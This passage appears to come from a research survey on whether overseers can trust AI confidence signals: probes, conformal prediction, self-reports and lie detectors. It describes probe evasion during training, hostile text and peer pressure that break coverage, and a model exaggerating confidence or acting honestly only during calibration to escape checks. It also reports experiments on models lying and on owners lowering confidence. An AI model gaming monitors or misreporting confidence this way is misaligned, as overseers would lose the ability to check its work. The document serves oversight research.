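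*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. A probe scored the hidden states for harmfulness as the model answered, and training pushed them towards the harmless side. The researchers compared three versions:

- a frozen probe, which never changed;
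- an updated probe, which got some further training on the model's new hidden states after each step;
- a retrained probe, which started again from scratch after each step.

With the frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while the answers stayed harmful, averaging above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hidden states for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction, carrying the harmful ones across the probe's boundary. Suppose the probe flags any answer it scores above 0, and harmful answers average 2 and harmless ones −2. If training lowers every probe score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the typical harmful answer no longer triggers the probe.

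The updated probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees as it tracked changes in the hidden states, and harmfulness fell substantially. The retrained probe gave similar results. But less harmful responses weren't always good answers. Many were garbled, and others avoided the request by misreading it. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, a model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish. At the selected stages of training, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses.

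New probes could still detect harmfulness after training, even when the models had been trained against the frozen probe. Their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. When the researchers used updated probes to make Qwen3-14B more honest, new probes for dishonesty also worked about as well as before. An overseer who can train a new probe on labelled examples can therefore recover the signal, at least after short training runs (50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty). Longer training might hide more of it.

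Another way to protect the signal is to run the probe on a copy of the model that training can't change. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. When one probe flagged a possible false claim, the model had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes then scored the response, and those scores were the reward. During training, these reward probes ran on the original model's hidden states as it processed the text, so the model being trained could raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by shifting its own hidden states. It might still learn to write text that these probes wrongly score highly.

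The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims before any correction. The rest came from corrections, including the effect of earlier corrections on the text that followed. During correction, the researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own hidden states to pick the best of 32 attempted corrections. This improved the results slightly, which is indirect evidence that probes for factual errors can still work after this kind of training.

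### Comparing the signals under the same fine-tune

None of the studies described here compares how the same fine-tune affects an external layer, a probe and a self-report. Xie and colleagues come closest, but they didn't test a probe, and they measured self-reports and option probabilities on different tasks. The results above therefore can't show which signal is most robust. The harmfulness probes may have lasted better than the conformal thresholds because their labels don't depend on the model, or because the researchers judged the probes mainly by ranking.

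An overseer could run the missing comparison on their own model with a few hundred graded questions. They would score each signal on the old model, on the new model without refitting, and on the new model after refitting with a separate graded batch. If a signal recovers after refitting, only its old fit was out of date. If it doesn't, fine-tuning has probably removed information that the signal needs, and the overseer will have to check more answers or find another signal.

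## How each signal holds up against hostile inputs

Language models often read text that neither the overseer nor the user wrote, such as web pages, retrieved documents and messages from other AI agents. Someone who controls part of that text can try to make a wrong answer look trustworthy. This can work on any model that is influenced by what it reads, even one with no aim to deceive.

Hostile text undermines the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction because it breaks exchangeability. An attacker chooses changes that raise the right answer's nonconformity score, so the score tends to exceed the threshold that the overseer has already set using ordinary cases. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) found that very small hostile changes to small photographs could push a standard conformal layer's coverage close to zero.

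### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by assuming a limit on how much the attacker can change.

1. Choose a limit r on the distance between the original input and the altered one. For images, this is often the straight-line distance between their pixel values.
2. Compute the threshold from clean calibration cases, as usual.
3. For each option, find the lowest nonconformity score it could have on any input within r of the one received. This is its worst-case score.
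4. Return every option whose worst-case score is at or below the threshold.

This works because the original input must lie within r of the altered one. If the ordinary layer would have included the right answer for the original input, that answer's score on the original was at or below the threshold, so its lowest score within r of the altered input is too. The robust set therefore contains the right answer at least as often as the ordinary set would on clean inputs.

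Allowing for such attacks makes the sets larger. In the earlier example, the threshold was 0.83 and the four options scored 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, so the ordinary set contained the first two. If an attacker could shift any score by up to 0.10, the third option's worst-case score would be 0.80 and the set would grow to three. If the shift could be 0.15, the set would contain all four options and the overseer would learn nothing from it.

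Exact worst-case scores are usually too hard to compute for a neural network, so researchers use bounds on them. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, built image classifiers whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs. The bound is then the ordinary score minus a fixed amount proportional to r. They aimed for 90% coverage on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with r set to 0.02. Their sets held 111 classes on average and contained the right one 97.4% of the time. A rival method returned all 1,000 classes for every image. A set of 111 rules out most of the classes, but an overseer who accepts an answer only when it is alone in its set would accept very few answers.

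The main alternative, randomized smoothing, works with any image classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the scores, because this average changes only slowly as the input changes. The model must run on every copy, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cut the number of copies from about 2,000 to 150 on small photographs.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy, because they bound the coverage itself instead of each score. If the layer has coverage β on clean inputs with noise of standard deviation σ, its coverage on altered inputs is at least

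Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ at 0.5 and r at 0.25, an overseer who wants 90% coverage under attack has to calibrate for 96.3%. The guarantee is an average over the random noise, so the noise has to be unpredictable to the attacker.

It takes less computation to calibrate on inputs altered in the way the overseer expects an attacker to alter them. Qian and Xing (2025) tested this in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, using four image datasets and a 90% coverage target. Coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths, provided they had roughly anticipated the strength. A stronger attack than expected would lower coverage, and a weaker one would leave the prediction sets larger than necessary. Also training the classifier on altered images made the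 prediction sets substantially smaller. This approach doesn't guarantee coverage against the worst change an attacker could find.

### Why image bounds fit text poorly

A small change to an image usually leaves the right answer the same, but adding "not" to a text can reverse it. Words also can't naturally be given a little random noise, and two texts can differ in length, so straight-line distance doesn't apply. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives the discrete nature of text as one reason why guaranteed defences have had limited use in language tasks. The networks that Massena and colleagues used aren't a ready substitute either. They note that attention-based networks, which include language models, generally lack the property their bound needs.

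For text, researchers often state guarantees in terms of edits instead, meaning the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) classifies many copies of a text, each with a random selection of its tokens deleted, and takes the most common label. Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion. If an attacker replaces one token, the replacement is deleted from 90% of the copies, which then look just like copies of the original. The replacement can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most ten percentage points. A label that wins 95% of the vote on the original text keeps its majority after up to five replacements, because all five are deleted from about 59% of the copies (0.9⁵) and the label's share falls by at most 41 points, to 54%.

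This protects against a few changed words but not against a hostile passage. If an attacker inserts 100 tokens, the chance that random deletion removes all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so almost every copy contains some of the passage and the bound is useless. A higher deletion rate would help but would leave less of the original text to classify. Huang and colleagues adapt the rate to the length of the text, because longer texts can lose more tokens before accuracy suffers. Their guarantee also applies to a text classifier's chosen label, not to the coverage of a conformal layer around a language model.

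### Same question, different scoring

An attacker may not need to alter the question. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (September 2026), Hu and Su calibrated a conformal layer on four open models, of seven to nine billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions alone. They then tested the same layer with messages in the prompt in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows average coverage over three runs.

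| What the model saw | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Peers who all gave the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.3% |
| Peers who disagreed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| Peers who all gave the right answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

When the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, they pushed the right answer out of the set in 19.8% of cases and brought it in in only 3.2%, which accounts for the drop. The threshold was already very loose, admitting any option with a probability of at least 0.0004, so the model gave the right answer almost no probability in the cases where it was pushed out.

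Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift. The questions come from the same distribution as before, but the context has changed how the model scores the answers. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 when it works alone and 0.25 after it reads the other agents' messages. If the set admits only options at 0.42 or more, it loses the right answer even though the question is the same.

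Giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones can't fix this. The new questions look exactly like the old ones, so every question gets a weight of 1 and the threshold doesn't move. An overseer could instead treat the messages as part of the input and weight by those. But the overseer would have to estimate how common each kind of message will be, and the attacker can change the messages afterward.

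Giving each model its own threshold didn't solve the problem either. When the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, coverage was still only 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama and 74% for Mistral, while Gemma stayed at 90%. The models' confidence when working alone doesn't explain the difference. Gemma and Qwen alone gave the right answer almost the same average probability, about 0.75, but the peers' messages lowered it by 0.15 for Gemma and by 0.75 for Qwen. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, was the most confident when alone, yet its coverage fell to 63%.

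How often a model changed its answer under pressure was a better guide. In two sets of tests with six models each, the rank correlations between this rate and coverage under pressure were −0.89 and −0.71. An overseer can measure the rate before choosing a model, and Hu and Su found that the results carried over to most other kinds of task.

Calibrating on cases that included the hostile messages could restore 90% coverage. For a system that averaged the four models' probabilities, this raised the average prediction set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. If the system acted only when its set held a single answer, it would act on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% with no peers and clean calibration. As with robust conformal prediction for images, the overseer restores coverage mainly by accepting fewer answers. The overseer also has to know in advance what kind of pressure to calibrate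 for.

These results come from open models that are small by current standards. A frontier model might resist such messages better, but the 32-billion-parameter model did poorly, so size alone may not help.

### A signal that hostile text can't reach

Another approach is to compute the signal from something the attacker doesn't control. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for an AI agent that schedules industrial maintenance. The agent reads sensor data and manuals, then issues work orders. A separate program uses only the sensor data to predict how many operating cycles the machine has left, and a conformal layer puts an interval around that prediction. Hostile text in a manual can't change the interval because the calculation doesn't use the manuals.

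A fixed rule turns the interval into a decision. In tests on simulated aircraft engines, the rule was to maintain the engine immediately if the whole interval was below 25 cycles, do nothing if it was all above 60, and otherwise inspect. The monitor rejects any work order whose urgency doesn't match the rule's decision. Suppose the prediction is 70 cycles, with an interval from about 42 to 98, and a hostile passage leads the agent to order immediate maintenance. The monitor rejects the order because the rule calls for an inspection. A monitor that checked only whether the agent reported the remaining life truthfully would miss this.

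With Qwen3-14B as the agent, hostile text obtained its intended urgency in 0% of cases, compared with 29% when instructions in the prompt were the only defence. The monitor blocks every urgency that the rule doesn't support, so the 0% result mainly shows that the software worked as intended.

The monitor measures much less than a general confidence signal would. It can't detect whether the agent ordered the right part, chose a qualified technician or picked a sensible time. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested hostile text aimed at these details, the monitor didn't stop it. They argue that protecting urgency matters most because they put the cost of a missed failure at $50,000 and that of most other mistakes at $100 to $2,000.

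Although the interval is independent of the text, false sensor readings can move it, and the monitor would then enforce the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore added a check based on the machine's history. Remaining life should never rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. Across 10,196 test readings, this check cut a hidden attacker's reach on healthy engines from 0.529 to 0.046, while the monitor sent 2.7% of clean readings to a person. The check is weaker if false readings have already entered the history. With both checks in place, sensor attacks still succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with 54% for the defensive prompt.

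Most questions put to a language model can't be checked against a sensor, but an overseer can sometimes get similar protection by running the model a second time without the untrusted text. In Hu and Su's experiment, the scores from the model working alone kept their 90% coverage whatever the peers wrote, because they didn't depend on the peers. The overseer could use the second run's prediction set, or send the case to a reviewer when the two runs disagree. This gives up the benefit of honest peers, which raised coverage to about 94%. A second run also can't help when the question is about the untrusted text itself.

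### Self-reports and probes

A model's stated confidence depends on everything in its prompt, including any hostile text. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found that attacks could lower average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers too. Most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made things worse. They tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

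Their attacks also aimed to lower confidence. If a right answer gets a low score, the overseer checks it unnecessarily. An attacker who can raise the confidence of a wrong answer does more harm, because the overseer may accept it without checking. As described earlier, even irrelevant remarks before a question raised stated confidence, which suggests that attacks that raise confidence should be tested too. Hu and Su say that coverage also collapsed with stated confidence, as it did with token probabilities, but they don't report those results because others can't reproduce them from the released data.

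The evidence on probes that predict wrong answers is mostly indirect, because none of the studies described earlier had an attacker choosing inputs to fool the probe. A probe that has learned a by-product of errors, such as the length or wording of an answer, could fail if an attacker controls that by-product. In the forecasting study, removing a news article often moved both the probe's score and the stated probability, so adding a false article could presumably move both. Reading the hidden states directly may avoid a distorted self-report, but what the model has read still affects those states.

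Where the probe reads may matter more. Most language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of a question depends only on the text up to that point. If an untrusted document follows the question, it can't affect a probe that reads the end of the question. That probe would estimate how well the model could answer without the document, much like the second run without untrusted text. A probe that reads the end of the document could still be affected. An overseer would have to test whether the earlier reading is a useful guide to the final answer.

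External signals differ in the same way. The maintenance monitor and the conformal layer that Hu and Su tested are both outside the language model, but hostile text could affect only the conformal layer. Hu and Su also averaged the probabilities of four models, but coverage still fell from 90.1% to 75.7% because all four had read the same false messages. For hostile inputs, whether a signal is internal or external matters less than which channels feed into it and who can write to them.

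## What can be guaranteed when the model may misreport on purpose

Economists and statisticians have long studied how human forecasters strategically misreport when they have something to gain from a particular forecast. Their results show what an overseer can still rely on if a model misreports its confidence, for instance to avoid a check.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a model believes its answer has probability p of being right, states a confidence of r, and receives the Brier score as a penalty. Its expected loss is

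p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, so the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.41 if it reports 0.9, so exaggerating adds 0.16 to its expected loss. If reporting 0.9 also lets the answer through without a check by the overseer, and avoiding the check is worth more than 0.16 to the model, it does better by exaggerating.

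The "worth" of escaping a check may come from training. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers training that rewards a model both for accurate confidence and for getting permission to act. This worth then depends on the size of the second reward relative to the first. The calculation also assumes that the model minimizes only its average loss. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a scoring rule may be proper for such an agent but not for a risk-averse one.

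An overseer who knows how much the model gains by escaping a check can allow for the exaggeration. Suppose checking is worthwhile only for answers with less than a 40% chance of being right, and escaping a check is worth 0.09. The overseer accepts answers with a reported confidence of at least 0.7. If the model assigns an answer a 40% chance, reporting 0.7 would lose it (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.09, exactly what it would gain by escaping the check. For anything less likely, the loss would exceed the gain, so the model reports its actual confidence and the overseer checks the answer. For anything between 0.4 and 0.7, the model reports 0.7. The overseer therefore accepts exactly the answers not worth checking, even though many of the reports are false. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a threshold exists for every proper score, as long as escape isn't worth too much.

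That condition is hard to meet when the overseer needs high reliability. In the earlier example, where an error cost $100 and a check cost $10, the overseer should check any answer with less than an 85% chance of being right. Stated confidence can't exceed 1, so exaggerating its confidence in an answer it believes at 0.85 lowers the model's expected score by at most 0.15², or 0.0225. If escaping a check is worth 0.16, the model gains by claiming certainty for every answer it believes more than 60% likely to be right, and no confidence threshold can screen out the doubtful ones. The overseer can instead accept a random 14% of the answers for which the model claims certainty (0.0225/0.16) and check all the others. The model then escapes checks too rarely to gain by exaggerating when its confidence is below 0.85, but the overseer has to check most of the good answers too.

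The overseer also has to know how much escape is worth to the model. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes paying experts an amount that offsets their interest in the decision, which likewise requires knowing how large that interest is. If the decision maker knows this only roughly, the payments limit how far the reports can stray from the truth but don't guarantee honesty.

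### Choosing which answers to score

A scoring rule works only if the overseer finds out whether the answer was right. Suppose the overseer checks and scores only low-confidence answers. A model whose actual confidence is 0.5 then loses 0.25 on average if it reports 0.5 and nothing if it reports 0.9, because the overseer doesn't score high-confidence answers. Checking this way rewards exaggerated confidence even if the model has no other reason to avoid a check.

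Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analysed a related problem in which a model reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer, and the overseer can test only some of the parts. If the overseer tests the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid scrutiny by calling everything unimportant. If the choice of tests doesn't depend on the report, honest reporting is again the model's best strategy. The researchers also explained the payoffs to five commercial models and let them choose how to report. The models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them honestly, depending on how the tests were chosen.

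For confidence reports, the overseer could score a random 10% of all answers, whatever their stated confidence, and leave any other checks out of the score. Saying 0.9 instead of 0.5 would then worsen the model's average score by 0.016 instead of 0.16, so the score would have to count ten times as much to have the same effect. The overseer also has to commit to the 10% in advance. Otherwise, the paradox of penalties described in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) can arise. When an auditor can choose how often to check, a heavier penalty leads it to check less often, and the amount of misconduct ends up depending on the auditor's own costs and benefits.

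In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI agent that isn't scored but earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The user sees results only for the tasks she gives it. They prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by reporting falsely.

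They then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks with a low chance of success. On real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, the game doubled the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.192. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. The prompt described the incentive, so the experiment shows that a model can respond to such an incentive, but it doesn't show that models in ordinary use do.

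### What a calibrator can undo

If a model exaggerates its confidence consistently, a calibrator can correct it. Suppose the model always reports 0.8 when its actual estimate is 0.5, and 0.97 when its estimate is 0.9. If those estimates are accurate, the model will be right in about 50% of the graded cases where it reports 0.8 and about 90% of those where it reports 0.97, so isotonic regression can map the reports back to 0.5 and 0.9. This works equally well whether the model exaggerates by accident or on purpose.

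A calibrator can't separate answers that have the same stated confidence. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60 of its answers are each 95% likely to be right and another 40 are each 50% likely, so about 23 of the 100 are wrong. If it reports these estimates honestly, an overseer can check the 40 doubtful answers and find about 20 of the errors. If it reports 95% for all 100, the calibrator lowers every score to 77%. That is right on average, but the overseer can now only pick 40 answers at random, which would catch about nine errors.

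*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) states this limit precisely. It combines every term in the earlier decomposition of the Brier score except the calibration penalty into refinement, the best score anyone could get by replacing each stated number with another. In the example, refinement is about 0.129 for the honest reports and 0.177 for the uniform ones (lower is better). Recalibration can leave refinement unchanged or make it worse, as *CalArena* (2026) notes, but can't improve it.

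Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's misreporting in the Confidence Game destroyed 68% of what a trusting user would have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained, so even a user who knew exactly how the model misreported couldn't have recovered that part.

A calibrator also fails if the model behaves differently while the overseer is collecting graded cases. In the example, the model could report honestly during calibration, so that the calibrator learns to leave 0.95 unchanged, and afterwards report 0.95 for every answer. A conformal threshold fails in the same way. The overseer can make this harder by choosing calibration cases at random from ordinary use, after the model has answered. The model then has no signal of which answers will be graded, but it could still change its behaviour after the overseer has fitted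 the calibrator.

### A guarantee against any sequence

One method gives a guarantee even then. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust a conformal layer after every case. Let α be the error rate the overseer wants and α_t the rate the layer aims for at step t. After the overseer learns the right answer, err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed it and 0 if not, and the layer updates its aim:

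α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, each miss lowers the miss rate the method aims for by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The proof needs no assumption about the data. If α_t falls below 0, the layer returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and α_t has to rise. If α_t goes above 1, the layer returns an empty set, so it must miss and α_t has to fall. The aim therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since each update adds γ(α − err_t), the sum of these terms can't drift far from zero, and after T cases the average error rate is within

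(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

of the target. If α_1 is 0.1, γ is 0.05 and T is 1,000, this is 0.95/50, or 0.019. The layer misses between 8.1% and 11.9% of the time, even if a hostile model knows the current threshold and chooses its scores accordingly.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed threshold missed the target by a wide margin, while the adaptive one stayed close to it. They used a step size of 0.005 to keep the threshold steady, but such a small step makes the guarantee much weaker over short periods. After 1,000 cases, it guarantees only that average coverage is within 18.1 percentage points of the target.

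The method needs a response that can't be wrong. For multiple-choice questions, that is the full list of options. For free text, it could be passing the question to a person.

It also needs the right answer after every case, and an overseer who checks everything hardly needs a confidence signal. Updating only on a random sample of answers would reduce the checking. The bound would then apply to the sampled answers. It would apply to the rest only within sampling error, and only if the model can't tell which answers the overseer will check. If the overseer checked one answer in 20, reaching the 0.019 bound would take about 20,000 answers.

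### What an average leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the average over time, which is even weaker than the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a method that meets the same kind of target without using the data. It returns the largest possible set 90% of the time and the smallest possible set the other 10%.

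A hostile model can exploit a guarantee on the average miss rate by choosing where to fail. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks are critical and the layer misses the right answer on all 100. Those misses raise the average miss rate by at most one percentage point. They needn't raise it at all, because a 10% target already allows 1,000 misses, and the model only has to place 100 of them on the critical tasks.

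An overseer who can identify the critical tasks in advance could run a separate adaptive layer for them. But with 100 cases and the same step size, the bound is 0.19, so the layer could miss on up to 29 of the 100. A step size of 0.5 would reduce the bound to 0.028, but after a single miss the layer would typically return every option for the next several cases. If there are few critical tasks, the overseer may do better to check them all.

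Holding the average miss rate too close to its target also makes the layer less stable when nothing is wrong. If every case had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the average over 1,000 cases would typically differ from 10% by about 0.9 points by chance. To guarantee a much smaller deviation, a layer has to deliberately make some sets too large or too small. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a guarantee over T cases can tighten in proportion to 1/√T without slowing the rate at which an ordinary conformal layer becomes accurate on well-behaved data, but that any faster tightening does slow it. The paper's method uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the running average is about to leave the permitted range.

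### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A layer can force its average error to match a target, and a forecaster can do something similar with its stated probabilities. Foster and Vohra (1998) prove in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster that knows nothing about the events can still become calibrated on any sequence of them, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random. One way is to keep a record for each probability it might state. If 40% has been too low and 50% too high, the forecaster picks between the two at random. An opponent who chooses the outcomes without knowing which one it will pick can't make both records worse.

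Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, call a test manipulable if an ignorant forecaster can pass it whatever happens. They show that this is true of every test in a broad class that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. They construct a nonmanipulable test, but it requires the forecaster to state in advance what it would predict after every possible history. An overseer who sees only one answer and one confidence level at a time doesn't have that information.

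Foster and Vohra's strategy requires a model to see how its earlier answers turned out, so a model that answers each question afresh can't follow it. Manipulation by a model that knows how likely its answers are to be right may be the greater concern. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that an informed forecaster can pass the calibration test by blending confident and doubtful cases. In the example of 100 answers, suppose the overseer accepts everything reported at 0.85 or above. The model can group 17 of the 40 doubtful answers with the 60 good ones and report 0.85 for all 77. About 65 or 66 of them will be right, which is 85%, so the reports are calibrated even though the overseer accepts 17 answers with even odds without checking them.

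A calibration score can reward misreporting. Suppose a model honestly rates its confidence in ten answers at 0.5, and six are right. It then gives two answers it knows are wrong. If it honestly rates those at 0, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.083. If it rates them at 0.5, half of the 12 answers rated 0.5 are right and its ECE is 0. The Brier score would penalize this misreporting by adding 0.25 to the loss on each of the two answers. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no calibration measure for sequential forecasts can remove the incentive to misreport entirely while meeting two basic requirements, although some come close.

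A poor Brier score may mean that the questions were hard or that the model withheld information. Telling these apart requires other evidence of what information the model had.

### When no one can check the answers

All these methods depend on someone knowing which answers were right. An overseer can check a forecast once the outcome is known, and can use a program to check a formal proof. But they may be unable to judge a long security review or a research plan, even after spending a lot of time on it.

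The overseer could use another model as the grader, but the guarantees would then cover only the grader's verdicts, as with the conformal sets for free text. Suppose an adaptive layer holds the apparent error rate at 10%, and the grader never rejects a right answer but misses 30% of the wrong ones. The true error rate is then about 14%. If the model learns to make errors that the grader misses 90% of the time, the apparent rate could stay at 10% even if every answer were wrong.

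Proper scoring has the same problem, because it rewards a model for predicting the grader's verdict even when that verdict is wrong. If a model thinks its answer has a 20% chance of being right but a 90% chance of satisfying the grader, the Brier score rewards it for saying 0.9, which is its honest estimate of whether the grader will accept the answer.

Zhang and colleagues mention two methods that don't require known answers. Peer prediction rewards a model when its reports agree with another model's or help predict them, so it can reward two models for making the same mistake. In debate, models argue opposing sides before a judge, which helps only if the judge can follow the arguments well enough to pick the right side.

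Without known answers, an external layer can still measure agreement between samples, but the overseer can't convert that agreement into an error rate. The overseer can train a probe on questions with known answers and apply it to the rest, but can't measure whether it still works there, and probes have often transferred poorly to new kinds of question. However, a probe doesn't rely on the model's own reports.

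Self-report is the easiest of the three to falsify, but low stated confidence may still be informative. If a model gains by avoiding checks, it has no reason to invent doubt, so an admission of doubt is better evidence than a claim of certainty. This doesn't always hold. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) points out that false doubt can help a model avoid commitment or accountability. When the overseer responds to doubt with closer scrutiny, however, false doubt wastes some effort but is less harmful than false certainty, which can let an error through.

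## Experiments on detecting models that lie or underperform on purpose

Most experiments on deceptive models test lies about facts or about the model's own hidden behaviour, and few test false reports of confidence. *From Hallucination to Scheming* surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception and found that 42% cover claims about the world, such as invented facts, while only 16% cover attempts to mislead an evaluator. *The Confidence Game* showed that a language model will exaggerate its confidence when it gains by doing so, but neither it nor any experiment below tested a way to catch a model doing this. Two of the experiments below come close. In one, researchers asked models how far they believed their own deceptive answers. The other tested a way to detect when a model's owner had deliberately lowered its confidence.

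### Asking a deceptive model what it believes

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had three open models rate each of their answers on belief (how likely the answer was to be correct) and commitment (how firmly the model could defend it if challenged). When the researchers told the models to give a false answer, average belief was between 0.05, the lowest score allowed, and 0.115. When they also told the models to report the highest confidence they could justify, commitment rose but belief barely changed. For Qwen3-32B on a set of ethical dilemmas, commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 while belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

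Other scenarios put the models under pressure without telling them to lie. A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, judged which responses were deceptive from the reasoning and the answer. Low belief identified these responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The third model seldom deceived unless told to, which left too few cases for a precise result. Commitment was a weaker signal for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73. Fine-tuning Qwen to prefer unethical choices also raised its commitment to deceptive answers by about 0.10 but hardly changed its belief in them. An overseer should therefore ask how likely an answer is to be true, not how well the model could defend it. Human readers, however, may be swayed by commitment. When shown two deceptive responses to the same prompt, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in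 78% of comparisons.

These models had no particular reason to lie about their belief, since nobody told them that an overseer would use the rating to decide what to check, and no training had rewarded high ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a model can mislead a user and still answer honestly when asked whether the answer is true, but it doesn't show that the model would stay honest if a low rating had bad consequences for it. The ratings may also not require self-knowledge. A fresh copy of the model, shown only the question and the answer, still gave lower belief ratings to deceptive answers (0.16 to 0.56) than to other answers (0.77 to 0.81). Another model of similar ability might have done as well, but Asad and colleagues don't report that comparison.

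### Confidence that the owner has lowered

A model can also do harm by understating its confidence. A lender could have its model report low confidence for applicants it doesn't want to serve, then send them through a slow review without ever refusing them. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could detect this. In one data set, they lowered a small classifier's confidence for applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of all cases.

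Accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an auditor who measured only accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.009 to 0.029. In the confidence range where these applicants now fell, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.11. On a set of photographs, the corresponding gap was 0.58.

The check works only if the auditor's graded cases include enough of the affected group, and it became less reliable as the researchers removed such cases. Poor calibration can also have innocent causes, so a bad result calls for investigation but doesn't prove tampering. The auditor must also know that the scores come from the model in use. Rabanser and colleagues designed a cryptographic proof of this that keeps the model's weights secret. The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan application, but they estimate it would take over five minutes per photograph for their largest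 image classifier, which is far smaller than a language model.

### Four lie detectors and 31 models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a much larger test of lie detection. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. They began with models told to lie. For each of 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, they chose trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked these questions with instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. They compared four detectors:

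- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer, but not the instruction to lie, and rates how sure it is that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, reads the hidden states over the whole answer.
- The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows the answer with 50 yes-or-no questions on other matters and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
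- The Did-You-Lie probe, which was new, asks the model whether it lied and reads the hidden state at its reply. Its training examples included models that lied and then denied it, so the reply itself doesn't have to be true.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, where chance is 0.5. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Some of the judge's improvement probably comes from having reasoning to read, since its four lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60, were all on models that don't reason before they answer.

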